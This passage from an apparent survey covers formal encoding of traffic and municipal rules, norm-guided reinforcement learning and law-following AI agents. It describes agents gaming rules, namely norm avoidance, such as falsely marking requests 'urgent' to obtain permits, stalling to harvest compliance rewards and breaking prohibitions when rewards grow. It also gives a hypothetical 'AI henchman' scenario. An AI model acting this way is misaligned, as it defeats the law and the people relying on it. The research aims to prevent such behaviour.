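Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues, in *Validation of Autonomous Vehicle Overtaking under Queensland Road Rules*, used DDL instead. They argued that earlier studies had not dealt with both vague terms and exceptions. Under Queensland's rule 140, a driver must not overtake unless the driver has a clear view of approaching traffic and can overtake safely. With shortened names, their encoding is:

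```
r140:                         ⇒F overtake
r140exc:  clear_view, safe    ⇒P overtake

r140exc > r140
```

In temporal logic, the same rule could be a single line:

```
G(overtake → (clear_view ∧ safe))
```

For rule 140 alone, the two versions find the same breaches. The DDL version is easier to amend, as with the Privacy Act. It also records that the law permits safe overtaking, which matters if another rule depends on that permission.

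Neither version explains what "clear view" or "safe" means. Bhuiyan and colleagues say that DDL handles vague terms, but in their system other software does most of this work:

1. A driving simulator records the automated car's speed, direction and lane, along with its surroundings. One manoeuvre lasting 11.1 seconds yields 222 timestamps, or one every 50 milliseconds.
2. The program stores this information in two ontologies, which are structured databases of concepts and relationships, with 63 classes and 96 properties.
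3. For each atom in the rules, the program runs predefined queries and calculations to decide whether the atom is true. The overtaking rules needed 694 queries.
4. The program passes the true atoms and the rules to the DDL reasoner Turnip, which works out what the law required. For a car overtaking on the right, it has to consider rules 140, 142, 144 and 145.

If the person encoding a rule writes "safe" as a single atom, whoever writes the queries has to settle the hard legal question of what counts as safe. The team ran 40 experiments on eight traffic scenarios and found the results promising. They partly aimed to identify which terms need further interpretation before a vehicle can follow them. This is a sensible use of the system, since a regulator could then define those terms.

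Tests on simulated or recorded traffic show that a program can apply a formula, but not that the formula matches the law. Checking the formula against the law requires journeys that a court or a traffic lawyer has already judged.

Among later papers, *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, by Manas and Paschke, models exceptions because a car sometimes has to breach a rule to stay safe. *Ensuring Safety at Intelligent Intersections* (2024) starts from junction rules in LTL and computes whether vehicles can physically follow them, given how they move. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, cites two projects from 2024 that use language models. One translates traffic rules into metric temporal logic, and the other retrieves the relevant rules and reasons about them to choose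 the car's actions.

### What British law asks of a driverless car

A program that checks whether each manoeuvre is legal does not determine how many breaches are too many. Under section 1 of the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle passes the "self-driving test" if its makers designed it to travel autonomously and it can do so "safely and legally". Travelling legally means travelling "with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". The test depends on place and circumstances, so a car might pass on motorways but fail in city centres.

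The test doesn't require perfect obedience, but under section 8 the Secretary of State may suspend or withdraw an authorisation without the company's agreement if the vehicle has committed even one infraction. A car that crosses a solid line to avoid a child might therefore pass the test and still give the Secretary of State grounds to act.

These provisions call for two kinds of evidence. Before authorisation, the company has to show a low rate of infractions over many journeys. A checking program could count these infractions in simulations and road trials. After authorisation, section 16 allows the government to demand information to find out "whether, how or why" a vehicle broke the law. A violation specification can be used to determine whether it did, but explaining why requires a record of the rules the vehicle applied and the facts it assumed.

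The minister can't authorise any vehicles yet. The Act received Royal Assent in May 2024, but Part 1, which contains the test, was still not in force in June 2026. A statement of safety principles must also take effect first, which requires a vote of both Houses of Parliament. The government published a draft in its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). According to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026), the consultation ran until 9 September and the final statement should go to Parliament in 2027.

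The first of the draft's ten principles is that the vehicles should obey traffic law and the Highway Code. The Code contains both legal duties, marked with "must", and advice, marked with "should". A checking program has to distinguish the two, or it will report a car that ignores advice as having broken the law.

The government considered but rejected a numerical safety target, such as a percentage reduction in collisions compared with human drivers. There are too few self-driving vehicles in Britain to give statistically significant results, collision rates vary between types of road, and some police data are unreliable. These are good reasons not to set a collision target, but they apply less to infractions, which a program can count in simulation without waiting for accidents. This would require a machine-readable definition of each infraction and a decision on what rate is "acceptably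 low".

### A robot that checks its own plans

Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, had a simulated robot arm check each action against the law before carrying it out. The arm must push a 9-centimetre cube from one of the outer cells of a three-by-three grid to the opposite one. Each cell is 13.3 centimetres wide. The shortest route crosses the centre cell, which is normally off limits.

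The robot works in a loop:

1. A world model, which is a neural network that predicts the effects of actions, receives a camera image and the arm's own readings.
2. The planner proposes sequences of up to three pushes, and the world model predicts the result of each push.
3. Probes, trained to read specific features from the world model's internal state, estimate the cube's position and the colour of a sign.
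4. A DDL reasoner takes these estimates as facts and works out what is obligatory, forbidden and permitted.
5. The planner discards pushes that would put the cube in a forbidden position, chooses a plan from the rest, carries out its first push and starts again.

The main rules, with new labels, are:

```
centre:                        cube         ⇒O ¬in_cell(4)
green:                         sign(green)  ⇒P in_cell(4)
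red:                           sign(red)    ⇒O in_cell(4)
exit:                          cube         ⇒O ¬in_cell(4) ⊗ exit_cell(4)
freeze:  P in_cell(4), P ¬in_cell(4)        ⇒O ¬moving

green > centre,  green > exit
```

At the start, the sign turns yellow, which obliges the robot to take the cube to a yellow cell. The sign then turns green if the cube has stayed out of the centre so far, and red if it hasn't. A red sign creates a deliberate conflict between the rules "red" and "centre". The cube is then permitted both to be in the centre and to stay out of it, and "freeze" turns this combination into a duty not to move. A robot arm can reasonably stop when a conflict is unsettled, but stopping could be dangerous for a car on a motorway.

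Waldner and colleagues compared three agents over 400 runs each, using names from the BIO framework of beliefs, intentions and obligations. The "social" agent discards illegal pushes. The "realistic" agent ignores the law. The "deviant" agent gives a violation a penalty equal to half a cell's width, so it crosses the centre when that brings the cube closer to its goal by more than that distance.

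The law-observing agent kept every part of the cube out of illegal cells in 64.7% of runs, 5.9 times as often as the agent that ignored the law. But it reached its goal in only 66.2% of runs, while the other agent almost always did. This is partly because, under the rules, a robot that strays into the centre gets a red sign and has to stop.

The agent also responded to changes in the law. When it could have moved the cube into the centre, it did so 7.4% of the time while the sign forbade it and 53.5% of the time while the sign permitted it. In a second experiment, the team added a rule partway through each run that sent the cube back to its starting cell. The cube was in the centre then in 152 of the 400 runs, and in most of these it had been there lawfully until the change. Under the new rule, it was out by the next step in 114 of the 152. A delivery robot would face a similar change if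 its permit expired while it was in the square.

### From the world to the atoms

The law-observing agent broke the law in about a third of its runs, mostly because of errors in perception. When Waldner and colleagues gave it the cube's true position from the simulator, it complied in 93% of runs. They call the mismatch between the atoms in the legal reasoning and the world the "grounding isomorphism gap". It lowered compliance by 28.3 percentage points.

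The predicted position of the cube was wrong by 3.1 centimetres on average. A cube in the middle of a cell next to the centre has about 2 centimetres to spare, so an error of average size in the wrong direction is enough to cause a breach. One error in a hundred was 19 centimetres or more, which is larger than the width of a cell.

Errors of this kind also trigger duties that don't apply. In 68 of the 129 cases where the exit rule required the law-observing agent to leave the centre, the cube was not there. A delivery robot with the same fault would sound its siren on the street outside the square, breaking R2 while trying to obey R3.

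Compliance rose substantially, to 88.7%, when the planner added a safety margin by treating the cube as 4 centimetres larger than it was. The agent also reached its goal more often. But a margin can't handle the largest errors. A cube on this grid is never more than about 6 centimetres from the centre cell, so a margin of 19 centimetres would make every position illegal.

### From the verdict to the motion

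The second problem would remain even with perfect perception. The reasoner concludes that the cube must not be in the centre cell, but a planner needs to know which positions that rules out. It could mean the midpoint of the cube or any part of it. It could also apply to the cube's whole path, or only to the places where the cube comes to rest between pushes. Waldner and colleagues call this the ontological isomorphism gap. To measure it, they rescored the same runs under each reading, looking only at the ban on the centre cell:

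| Agent | Any part, whole path | Any part, at rest | Midpoint, whole path | Midpoint, at rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law-observing | 65.5% | 83.3% | 94.8% | 97.8% |
| Counts violations as a cost | 44.8% | 49.7% | 55.7% | 68.0% |
| Ignores the law | 11.3% | 13.0% | 13.8% | 35.2% |

The choice of reading changes the law-observing agent's score by up to 32.3 percentage points, more than the total effect of perception error. The agent planned with the same reading throughout, so the table shows how much the verdicts vary but not how an agent would behave if it planned with a different one.

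The legal reasoning took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, compared with 12.5 seconds of planning for each push. The system also logs which rule applied, on what facts and with what verdict. Waldner and colleagues could tell perception errors from reasoning errors by comparing this log with the simulator's record. An investigator under section 16 of the British Act would want a log like this, though on a real road no simulator supplies the true positions to check it against.

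The experiment used only one simulated arm and a few rules, and the team locked the cube's rotation to simplify the engineering. Even with the safety margin, the agent broke the law in about one run in nine, a rate regulators are unlikely to accept.

Better sensors and models should reduce perception errors, but they can't settle what a rule means. Waldner and colleagues propose that each rule come with the precise measure its drafters had in mind. For R1, the council would have to say whether a robot is in the square as soon as one wheel crosses the line.

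## Training agents to comply

The robot arm in the previous section needed a world model to check its plans against the law. Many robots have no such model and learn by trial and error. Their makers can either check each action just before the robot takes it or build the law into what the robot learns. A group at TU Wien in Vienna has developed methods of both kinds since 2021, with each new method addressing a fault in an earlier one.

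In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many rounds, it learns a policy that selects an action for each state to earn as much reward as possible. Later rewards count for less, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is typically around 0.9. In Q-learning, the method behind most of the work below, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total discounted reward expected after taking action a in state s. After each step, it moves this estimate part of the way towards the reward just received plus γ times the highest Q-value available in the next state. Once the estimates settle, the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. A delivery robot rewarded only for speed will learn to cut across the square.

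### Removing unlawful actions

The normative supervisor (2021) leaves the learned policy alone and steps in before each action. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, describe how it works:

1. A translator turns the current state into facts.
2. A second translator turns the norms into rules of defeasible deontic logic (DDL).
3. The theorem prover SPINdle works out which actions are forbidden, and the supervisor removes them.
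4. The agent takes the remaining action with the highest Q-value.

If no action remains, the supervisor scores each action to find the "lesser evil". It assumes that the action is obligatory, counts the rules that apply and subtracts the number that this assumption defeats. The agent then chooses among the actions with the highest score.

The group tested the supervisor on the arcade game Pac-Man, where the player collects food pellets in a maze with two ghosts. After eating a special pellet, Pac-Man can also eat the ghosts for 200 points each, but a "vegan" norm forbids eating them. The trained player ate an average of 1.74 ghosts per game without the supervisor and 0.043 with it. Hatschka and colleagues later improved on the 0.043 figure. With the supervisor, the player still won about 91% of its games, but its average score fell from 1,608 to 1,210, mainly because it earned far fewer points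 from ghosts.

Almost all the remaining violations happened when Pac-Man was trapped between two ghosts that it was not allowed to eat. Neufeld and colleagues proved that only one other kind of position, a dead end with a ghost at the exit, leaves Pac-Man without a lawful move. They also added a contrary-to-duty obligation that Pac-Man must stand still if it eats a ghost. With this obligation added, the supervisor offered only the action "stop" for a trapped position taken from the logs.

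The supervisor's main weakness is that the policy never learns about the norms. The policy can't learn to avoid corridors where it might get trapped, and it may keep choosing an action that the supervisor removes every time. In one test, an additional norm barred Pac-Man from the cells with the special pellets. Pac-Man could still win without them, but won only 13.9% of its games. Its second-best action was often to stop, so it stood still in front of a forbidden cell until a ghost caught it.

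In the group's traffic example, a car plans a route along a private road. The supervisor stops it at the entrance, and it has to turn round. If the road leading there is one-way, the car has no lawful move left.

Shielding, an older method for keeping learning agents safe, can look further ahead. Engineers write a safety requirement in linear temporal logic (LTL) and combine it with a simplified model of the environment. Before the agent starts, a program computes a shield that blocks every action that might lead to an unsafe state, or only those that are too likely to. Unlike the supervisor, shielding needs a model of the environment. It also needs a new shield whenever the rules change.

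A shield also treats a norm as a constraint, so it gives no guidance to a robot that someone has pushed into the square. The supervisor can handle this case because it uses DDL.

### Turning the prover's verdicts into penalties

Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, moved the prover into training. In norm-guided learning, the agent has one reward function for the task and another that gives −1 whenever the prover shows that the chosen action is forbidden and 0 otherwise. The agent learns separate Q-values for each. It can combine them in a weighted sum, or put compliance first and use the task Q-values only to choose among the actions that are best for compliance.

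The prover determines which actions to penalise, so nobody has to list them. In the test, the only duty was to be "benevolent". Two constitutive norms linked this duty to specific actions: eating a person counts as not being benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person.

Neufeld also proved that the size of the penalty doesn't affect which policies comply best, since doubling it doubles every policy's total penalty. If compliance comes strictly first, the penalty can therefore be any size. In the weighted version, someone still has to choose a number, because the weight determines how much violations count.

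The results for a very small maze with one ghost were:

| Training | Supervisor during play | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 0.851 | 68.5% |
| Ordinary | Yes | 0 | 46.6% |
| Norm-guided | No | 0.142 | 82.0% |
| Norm-guided | Yes | 0.001 | 86.3% |

Norm-guided learning recovered most of the performance that the player lost under the supervisor, but it was less reliable on its own than when combined with the supervisor, which gave the best results overall.

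In a larger maze, strict priority made Pac-Man stay where it started, because any move carried some risk of having to eat a ghost later.

A second fault was the flat penalty. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, demonstrated it with a game in which a travelling merchant collects wood and ore to sell at a market. Bandits attack in some areas. Under the "pacifist" norms, the merchant must stay out of those areas and, if attacked in one, must give up its goods instead of fighting. On the test map, the merchant could not avoid the first dangerous area. Once there, it fought, because it received the same single penalty whether it fought or surrendered, and fighting let it keep the goods. A delivery robot trained this way would have no reason to sound its siren in the square, since it would receive the same penalty whether or not it did.

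Neufeld fixed this by having the program count how many obligations each action breaks. The agent first looks for the actions with the best long-term compliance, then for those that break the fewest norms now, and finally for the best result in the task. With this change, the merchant gave up its goods. On another map, it entered a dangerous area that it could have avoided, because the detour led through two others. That is sensible if all breaches are equal, but a court would probably not accept avoiding two later illegal crossings as a defence for making one.

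Running a prover at every training step is slow, so the 2024 version calculates the number of violations in advance for every combination of relevant atoms and actions. For the merchant, this took about half a second and cut training time by more than 99%, although each additional atom doubles the number of combinations. The 2024 version still could not handle norms with deadlines, because the supervisor's version of DDL cannot express them.

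### Why rewarding compliance makes agents stall

Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express deadlines, and engineers already had a way to train agents with it. In 2019, Giuseppe De Giacomo and others introduced the restraining bolt, named after a device in *Star Wars* that keeps droids obedient. It pairs rewards with formulas in LTLf, a version of LTL for finite runs. A program converts each formula into an automaton, a machine whose state records the run's progress towards satisfying the formula. The agent sees the automaton's state along with its own, so it can learn from rewards that depend on earlier events.

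An agent rewarded for complying with a legal norm can collect more reward by making the run longer. A conditional duty such as "if b, then a" is also satisfied as long as b never happens, so the agent collects the reward at every step where it has not broken the norm.

In 2024, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, worked through a case where no reward is suitable. The merchant earns 50 points for each resource it collects and 100 for each one it unloads at the market. A norm forbids it to take wood, and it receives r points for every step without a violation. With γ = 0.9:

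- Taking the wood brings 50 points at once and 100 points six steps later, and costs one payment of r. The merchant leaves the wood alone only if r is more than 50 + 100 × 0.9⁶, or about 103.1.
- The merchant can also stay in a dangerous area and make 15 futile attempts to escape, which prolongs the run and earns five extra payments of r. It goes to market instead only if r is less than about 60.0.

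No number is both above 103.1 and below 60.0. Changing the discount factor might help, but the engineers may already have tuned it for the main task.

### Penalising violations instead

The normative restraining bolt instead uses violation specifications, which become true when the agent breaks a norm, and attaches a negative reward to each. The agent no longer earns a reward for avoiding every situation in which a norm applies, so it has no reason to stall.

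Let b be the condition that triggers a duty, a what the duty requires, and d its deadline. The violation formulas for the three temporal types of obligation are:

```
Punctual     (a whenever b):               F(b ∧ ¬a)
Maintenance  (from b, keep a until d):     F(b ∧ (¬d U ¬a))
Achievement  (after b, reach a before d):  F(b ∧ (¬a U d))
```

The maintenance formula is true if *a* fails at some point before the deadline has passed. The achievement formula is true if the deadline arrives and *a* has not happened.

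If the council sets a two-minute limit for leaving, the achievement formula fits that part of R3 well:

```
F(in ∧ ¬permit ∧ (in U timeout))
```

The siren is harder. One could treat it as a maintenance obligation that ends when the robot is outside. But the maintenance formula covers the moment of the deadline itself, so it would still require the siren in the first moment outside the square, when R2 already forbids it. A punctual duty that applies at every moment inside avoids the clash:

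```
F(in ∧ ¬permit ∧ ¬siren)
```

Once a formula that starts with F comes true, it stays true for the rest of the run, so the designers added a reset. After a breach of a punctual or achievement obligation, the automaton returns to its initial state. After a breach of a maintenance obligation, it returns to its previous state, so the agent keeps losing points while the breach continues. Without the reset, the merchant would have no reason to avoid a second dangerous area after entering the first.

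A permission becomes a reward that cancels a penalty. If an agent loses 9 points for entering the square, R4 adds 9 points for entering with a permit.

Each norm has its own penalty. This resembles Anderson's reduction with one violation constant per rule, and contrary-to-duty obligations cause no difficulty. With penalties of 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 for fighting there, the merchant gave up its goods in the area it could not avoid and stayed out of the next one. When required to reach the market before sunset, it took a shorter, less profitable route.

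### A penalty for crossing the square

In these tests, the group found the penalties by trial and error. A penalty has to be large enough to deter the robot. For example, suppose a robot without a permit saves 8 points by crossing the square. If the penalty for entering is p points, then without discounting, crossing is worth 8 − p and staying outside is worth 0, so any p above 8 deters the robot.

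This treats R1 as a rule about entering. If R1 instead forbids being in the square, the formula comes true again at every time step the agent spends inside. A four-step crossing then incurs a penalty of 4p, so any p above 2 is enough. The size of the penalty therefore depends on the same legal question as the verdicts on the robot arm.

Now add the duty to leave within two minutes, with a penalty of q, and go back to the rule about entering. Suppose the robot can earn 3 more points by waiting in the square for its next order until after the limit. With p = 9 and q = 4, the totals are:

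| Conduct | Points gained | Penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay outside | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross and leave in time | 8 | 9 | −1 |
| Cross and stay too long | 11 | 13 | −2 |

The robot stays outside. If a passer-by pushes it in, it incurs the entry penalty p whatever it does next, so only the penalty for staying, q, affects whether it leaves. Apart from p, leaving is worth 0 and staying is worth 3 − q, so q must be above 3 for the robot to leave.

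Each duty also needs a penalty that outweighs the gain from violating it, even when the total penalty is large. With p = 5 and q = 10, a robot that crosses and stays too long loses 4 points overall, but one that crosses and leaves in time gains 3, so the robot will cross.

### Computing penalties that respect priorities

Working out penalties by hand soon becomes impractical, particularly when norms conflict. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) introduced ordered bolts, for which the designer ranks the norms and a program computes the penalties. The method uses multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), in which the agent learns separate Q-values for several goals. Each norm gives the agent a separate goal, which is to break that norm as rarely as possible.

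A policy is "maximally compliant" if it is the best available policy for every norm at once, from every state. The main theorem is that any such policy minimises the discounted number of violations of each norm. A condition guarantees that such a policy exists:

```
In every state s, at least one action a
maximises Qᵢ(s, a) for every norm i.
```

Qᵢ(s, a) measures how well the agent can avoid breaking norm i after taking action a. The condition fails when norms conflict. For example, if a second ordinance required a robot to deliver medicine to a stall in the square by noon, a robot without a permit would have no action that was best for both norms.

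For such cases, the program looks for the policies that minimise violations of the top norm, then selects from those the ones that minimise violations of the second norm, and so on. The paper proves that such a policy always exists. To find the penalties, the program computes every policy that is best under some set of weights and identifies the one that fits the ranking. It then solves for the smallest penalties under which that policy beats all the others.

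The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of a maximally compliant policy, so most of the substance is in the condition and in the method for computing the penalties. Because violations are discounted, the policy may avoid one violation now by committing two later. With γ = 0.9, for example, two violations seven steps away count as 0.96 of a violation now. The guarantee covers optimal policies, which a trained agent only approximates.

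In the main test, the merchant's higher-ranked duty was to reach the market before sunset, and its lower-ranked duty was to avoid dangerous areas. With only the lower-ranked duty, it circled near its home until time ran out, because the only way to the market led through a dangerous area. With both duties, it crossed the dangerous area it could not avoid and went around the other. The program set the penalties at 15.5 for missing the sunset deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The lower-ranked duty needed the larger penalty, probably because breaking it brings more reward, so the size of a penalty is a poor guide to a norm's importance.

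For the pacifist norms, the program found that 2.9 and 67.7 were enough, where trial and error had led to 5 and 120.

Separate Q-values also allow a norm to be suspended or reinstated without retraining the agent. In one test, a permission to take wood if the merchant had none took effect after 15 steps. The merchant passed the first tree, took wood from the second and left the others alone. A council could switch on an emergency closure in the same way if the robot had already learned the relevant Q-values.

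The method's weakness is that it needs a lot of time and memory. Computing the two penalties for the sunset example took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory, even though the game's map is small. Each additional norm multiplies the number of states by the size of its automaton.

### The deep-learning version

Most real tasks are too large for a table of Q-values, so engineers replace the table with a neural network. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) combines normative restraining bolts with two standard methods: deep Q-networks (DQN), which estimate Q-values, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly. The network receives a description or images of the game, along with the current state of each norm's automaton.

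They also gave up strict rankings of norms, and they use a self-driving car to explain why. If the car's top norm is to avoid collisions, and every trip carries a tiny risk of one, then under a strict ranking the car would never drive. Pac-Man stayed still in the 2022 experiment for the same reason.

Their alternative is a program that searches for penalties. It tries 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000, trains agents with each combination and scores their behaviour. The score is a weighted sum of the average game result and the compliance with each norm, each measured on a scale up to 1. Compliance with a norm of the lowest rank has 10 times the weight of the game result, and compliance with one of the next rank up has 100 times. A large improvement on a minor norm can therefore outweigh a slight loss on a major one.

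The test used a maze with two ghosts and two special pellets, so Pac-Man could eat up to four ghosts per game. Besides the vegan norm, there was a "hungry" norm, which required Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reached 100. A contrary-to-duty norm required it to stop for one turn after eating a ghost. These are averages over 20 trained policies, each of which played 10,000 games:

| Norms in training | Method | Vegan violations per game | Hungry violations per game | Games won | Score |
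|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 3.71 | 0.65 | 84.2% | 1,490 |
| Vegan | DQN | 0.009 | – | 93.1% | 869 |
| Hungry | PPO | – | 0.056 | 83.2% | 1,441 |
| Hungry above vegan | PPO | 1.03 | 0.036 | 81.7% | 909 |
| Hungry above vegan | DQN | 0.09 | 0.41 | 18.1% | 44 |
| The same, plus stopping | PPO | 1.10 | 0.033 | 90.0% | 1,030 |

Most of the fall in score from 1,490 to 869 was unavoidable under the vegan norm. Four ghosts are worth 800 of the game's 1,795 points, so a vegan player can earn at most 995. The vegan player earned 87% of the points the norm allowed, while the unrestrained player earned 83% of the full amount.

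When the hungry and vegan norms conflict, the best possible result is to eat exactly one ghost per game. The agent trained with PPO came close, while the one trained with DQN broke the higher-ranked norm in two games out of five and rarely won. The contrary-to-duty norm required Pac-Man to stop after eating a ghost. The PPO agent violated it 0.003 times per game, and the DQN agent never did.

In another test, Pac-Man had explicit permission to eat the blue ghost but not the orange one, and again had to eat a ghost early. When the scoring came closer to a strict ranking, Pac-Man complied slightly better with the duty to eat early but broke the ban on eating the orange ghost considerably more often. This supports the argument from the garage, at least for that game.

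Neufeld and colleagues compare these results with published figures for two other methods, which plan with answer-set programming. Under the vegan norm, those methods had 0.06 and 0.19 violations per game. When only the orange ghost was off limits, all the methods did about equally well. The two planning methods trained on fewer samples, but they need a model of the environment and can handle only maintenance obligations.

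Learning from images worked for the vegan norm, with 0.0009 violations per game, but failed when the norms conflicted. The penalty for not eating a ghost comes long after Pac-Man should have eaten one, and the network did not learn the connection. The experiments also assume that the program always has the correct truth value of every atom. On a real robot, errors in detecting whether it is in the square would lead to penalties for lawful conduct and leave some breaches unpenalized.

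### Advisors and loopholes

The penalty schemes so far require someone to decide in advance which norms apply and what their exceptions are. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Luxembourg, leaves more of this to explicit reasoning. It compares the learning agent to Pinocchio, who will do anything for a reward, and a set of advisors to his conscience, Jiminy Cricket. The advisors represent interested parties, such as the user, the police and the manufacturer, and argue for and against applying a norm in the situation at hand. A symbolic program weighs the arguments and determines whether there has been a violation, and the agent learns from the verdict.

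The thesis builds on norm-guided learning and keeps its separation between a reasoner that judges and an agent that learns. It replaces the single DDL theory with arguments from several sides, which suits norms whose exceptions people dispute. It also proposes an algorithm for extracting these arguments automatically, because writing them all by hand would limit the method to small cases.

Alcaraz also identifies norm avoidance, a problem in which an agent can learn to create circumstances where a norm no longer applies. This resembles the way agents exploit flaws in a reward. For example, a robot might learn that council officers approve any request marked "urgent", and mark all its deliveries that way. It would then enter the square with a valid permit and violate none of R1 to R6. A robot that obtains a permit for a delivery that really is urgent produces the same sequence of atoms. To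 distinguish the two cases, the designer needs a rule about honest applications or an atom for whether the request is true.

### What becomes of deontic logic

Under penalties, a norm still holds after an agent breaks it, which is one of the central ideas of deontic logic. Penalties also keep the rules separate, so an agent that has broken R1 still has a reason to obey R3. The violation specifications remain readable, and a regulator could use the same formulas to test the trained agent.

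However, these formulas do not show what follows from the norms. Neufeld lists three things that LTL cannot represent well, even when norms are described only by their violations: strong permissions, duties that depend on other duties or permissions, and "counts as" rules. Someone has to work out the effect of all three before writing the formulas, as with the Privacy Act in the previous section.

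Using rewards for permissions can go wrong. Suppose entering the square carries a penalty of 9 points, and a permit cancels this with a reward of 9. The council then adds a second permission, for robots that carry medicine, and the encoder gives it another reward of 9. A robot with both a permit and medicine would now gain 9 points for entering. In DDL, the second permission would change nothing for that robot. The encoder can avoid the problem by first deriving the duties in DDL and then writing one violation formula that includes both exceptions.

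Another problem with penalties is that an agent will learn to break a prohibition if the reward for doing so is large enough. The robot that stays outside because p is 9 will learn to cross if its operator later raises the value of a quick delivery to 10 points and keeps training it. The council has not changed R1, so the robot has no more right to enter than before. Ordered bolts use penalties computed for one set of task rewards, so the makers would have to recompute them after such a change.

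Finally, a trained agent contains no norms that it could cite. Neufeld notes that the Q-values show little more than how likely violations are from a given point. She proposes running the prover again whenever the agent breaks a norm, to record which obligations were in force. That record would give an investigator a legal description of the breach, but would not explain why the agent chose it.

It therefore seems best to train a delivery robot with penalties and to keep a supervisor running during operation, as in the most successful of the 2022 tests. In training, the robot would learn to plan routes around the square. The supervisor could remove an unlawful action that training had failed to discourage, and would log the rule that prohibited it.

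## Language-model agents and legal rules

The methods in the previous sections all need someone to write the rules as formulas before the system runs, but a language model can read the ordinance in English. Suppose a delivery firm replaces its dispatch software with an agent built on such a model. The agent takes orders, plans routes, emails the council for permits and tells each robot where to drive. Its instructions contain R1 to R6 as the council wrote them, and a sentence telling it to obey them.

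The firm avoids the work of encoding the rules, which can take thousands of hours for a single legal code. The agent can also take account of laws that nobody at the firm thought to encode, such as the law on fraud when it fills in a permit application. But a lawyer no longer has a list of rules and priorities to check before the agent acts.

### Law-following AI

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, make the legal case for developers to design agents that follow the law in general, instead of building in particular commands. Earlier legal scholars mostly imagined engineers hard-coding a small, fixed set of formal rules, because they assumed computers could not interpret the open-ended language of statutes. O'Keefe and colleagues think progress in AI has undermined this assumption. They expect future agents to find the applicable laws, reason about them, keep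 track of amendments and consult a lawyer in hard cases.

O'Keefe and colleagues compare two kinds of agent, both loyal to the person or organisation they work for. A law-following AI refuses illegal instructions. An "AI henchman" breaks the law when this benefits its employer and it is likely to get away with it. A henchman may comply most of the time because a lawsuit would cost its employer money, but it weighs that expense against the benefits of breaking the law. In one of their scenarios, set in 2032, a president orders a team of military AI agents to kill an election rival, an order that a soldier would have a duty to refuse. The agents hack the rival's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. O'Keefe and colleagues think the case for law-following AI is strongest in government, partly because immunity often protects officials and the state from being sued afterwards.

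Researchers on normative multi-agent systems had already described both kinds of agent. A robot trained with penalties is a henchman in this sense, because it stays out of the square only while the penalty exceeds the value of the shortcut. A law-following AI resembles a BOID agent that ranks its obligations above its intentions and desires, but a BOID agent can obey only rules that someone has written into its list of obligations.

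O'Keefe and colleagues propose changing the law as well as the software. They want legislators to impose duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights. In Hohfeld's terms, people would hold claims against the agent, but the agent would hold none against them. Taken literally, R1 already addresses robots, but under present law a court would probably have to read it as a duty of the robot's operator.

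It is also hard to decide when an AI agent has broken a law written for people. One answer is to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken it. The Institute for Law & AI, where O'Keefe works, calls this the "Fictive Approach" and points out that it fails for laws that apply only to AI. R1 is such a law, because a pedestrian who walks into the square breaks no rule. Many crimes also require intent, and lawyers disagree about whether an AI system can have it.

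O'Keefe and colleagues care most about central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law. They don't ask for perfect obedience to every law, and would consider letting an agent take some actions that may turn out to be illegal. Their proposal leaves open how much risk is acceptable, as does the British test for driverless cars.

### The legal alignment programme

Alignment is the problem of specifying how AI systems should behave and getting them to behave that way. Developers now mostly train their models to follow specifications that the companies write themselves. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, survey a research programme that uses law for this purpose. Their main reason is legitimacy, since democratic legislatures make laws in public and courts have methods for settling disputes about what they mean. *Legal Alignment* sorts the research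 into three pathways:

- **Legal rules as content.** The system complies with the laws that would apply to a human doing the same work. Its designers have to choose the jurisdiction, the areas of law, the method of interpretation and the level of assurance, which can range from a probability to a formal guarantee.
- **Legal interpretation as a method.** The system interprets its own instructions as a judge would interpret a statute. Suppose they tell it to "respect privacy", and a user asks it to find out who owns an anonymous account. It would consider similar earlier cases and the purpose of the instruction.
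- **Legal institutions as a model.** Agency law limits what employees may do on behalf of an employer and sometimes obliges them to ask first. An AI assistant that makes payments could work under the same limits.

All three have counterparts in the formal work on norms. The first depends on regulative norms, and the choice of jurisdiction works like the subscript in Jones and Sergot's logic, which ties each "counts as" rule to one institution. The second includes the problem of ranking conflicting rules. OpenAI's specification for its models, for example, ranks instructions by a "chain of command", much as the superiority relation in defeasible deontic logic (DDL) ranks rules. The third covers roles and powers, such as whether an assistant's click on "buy" counts as a purchase by its user.

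The main difference is how an agent works out its duties from the rules. DDL has a proof procedure that anyone can repeat, while a language model has to interpret the English each time and may answer differently when someone rewords the question. Kolt and colleagues contrast language models with earlier attempts to computerise law by formalising it, but their list of technical options still includes translating laws into code and combining machine learning with symbolic reasoning.

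*Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (2026) presents a more confident view of learning from legal texts. It argues that statutes and case law already contain well-developed solutions to alignment problems in a form machines can learn from, and that these texts can "coach" AI systems.

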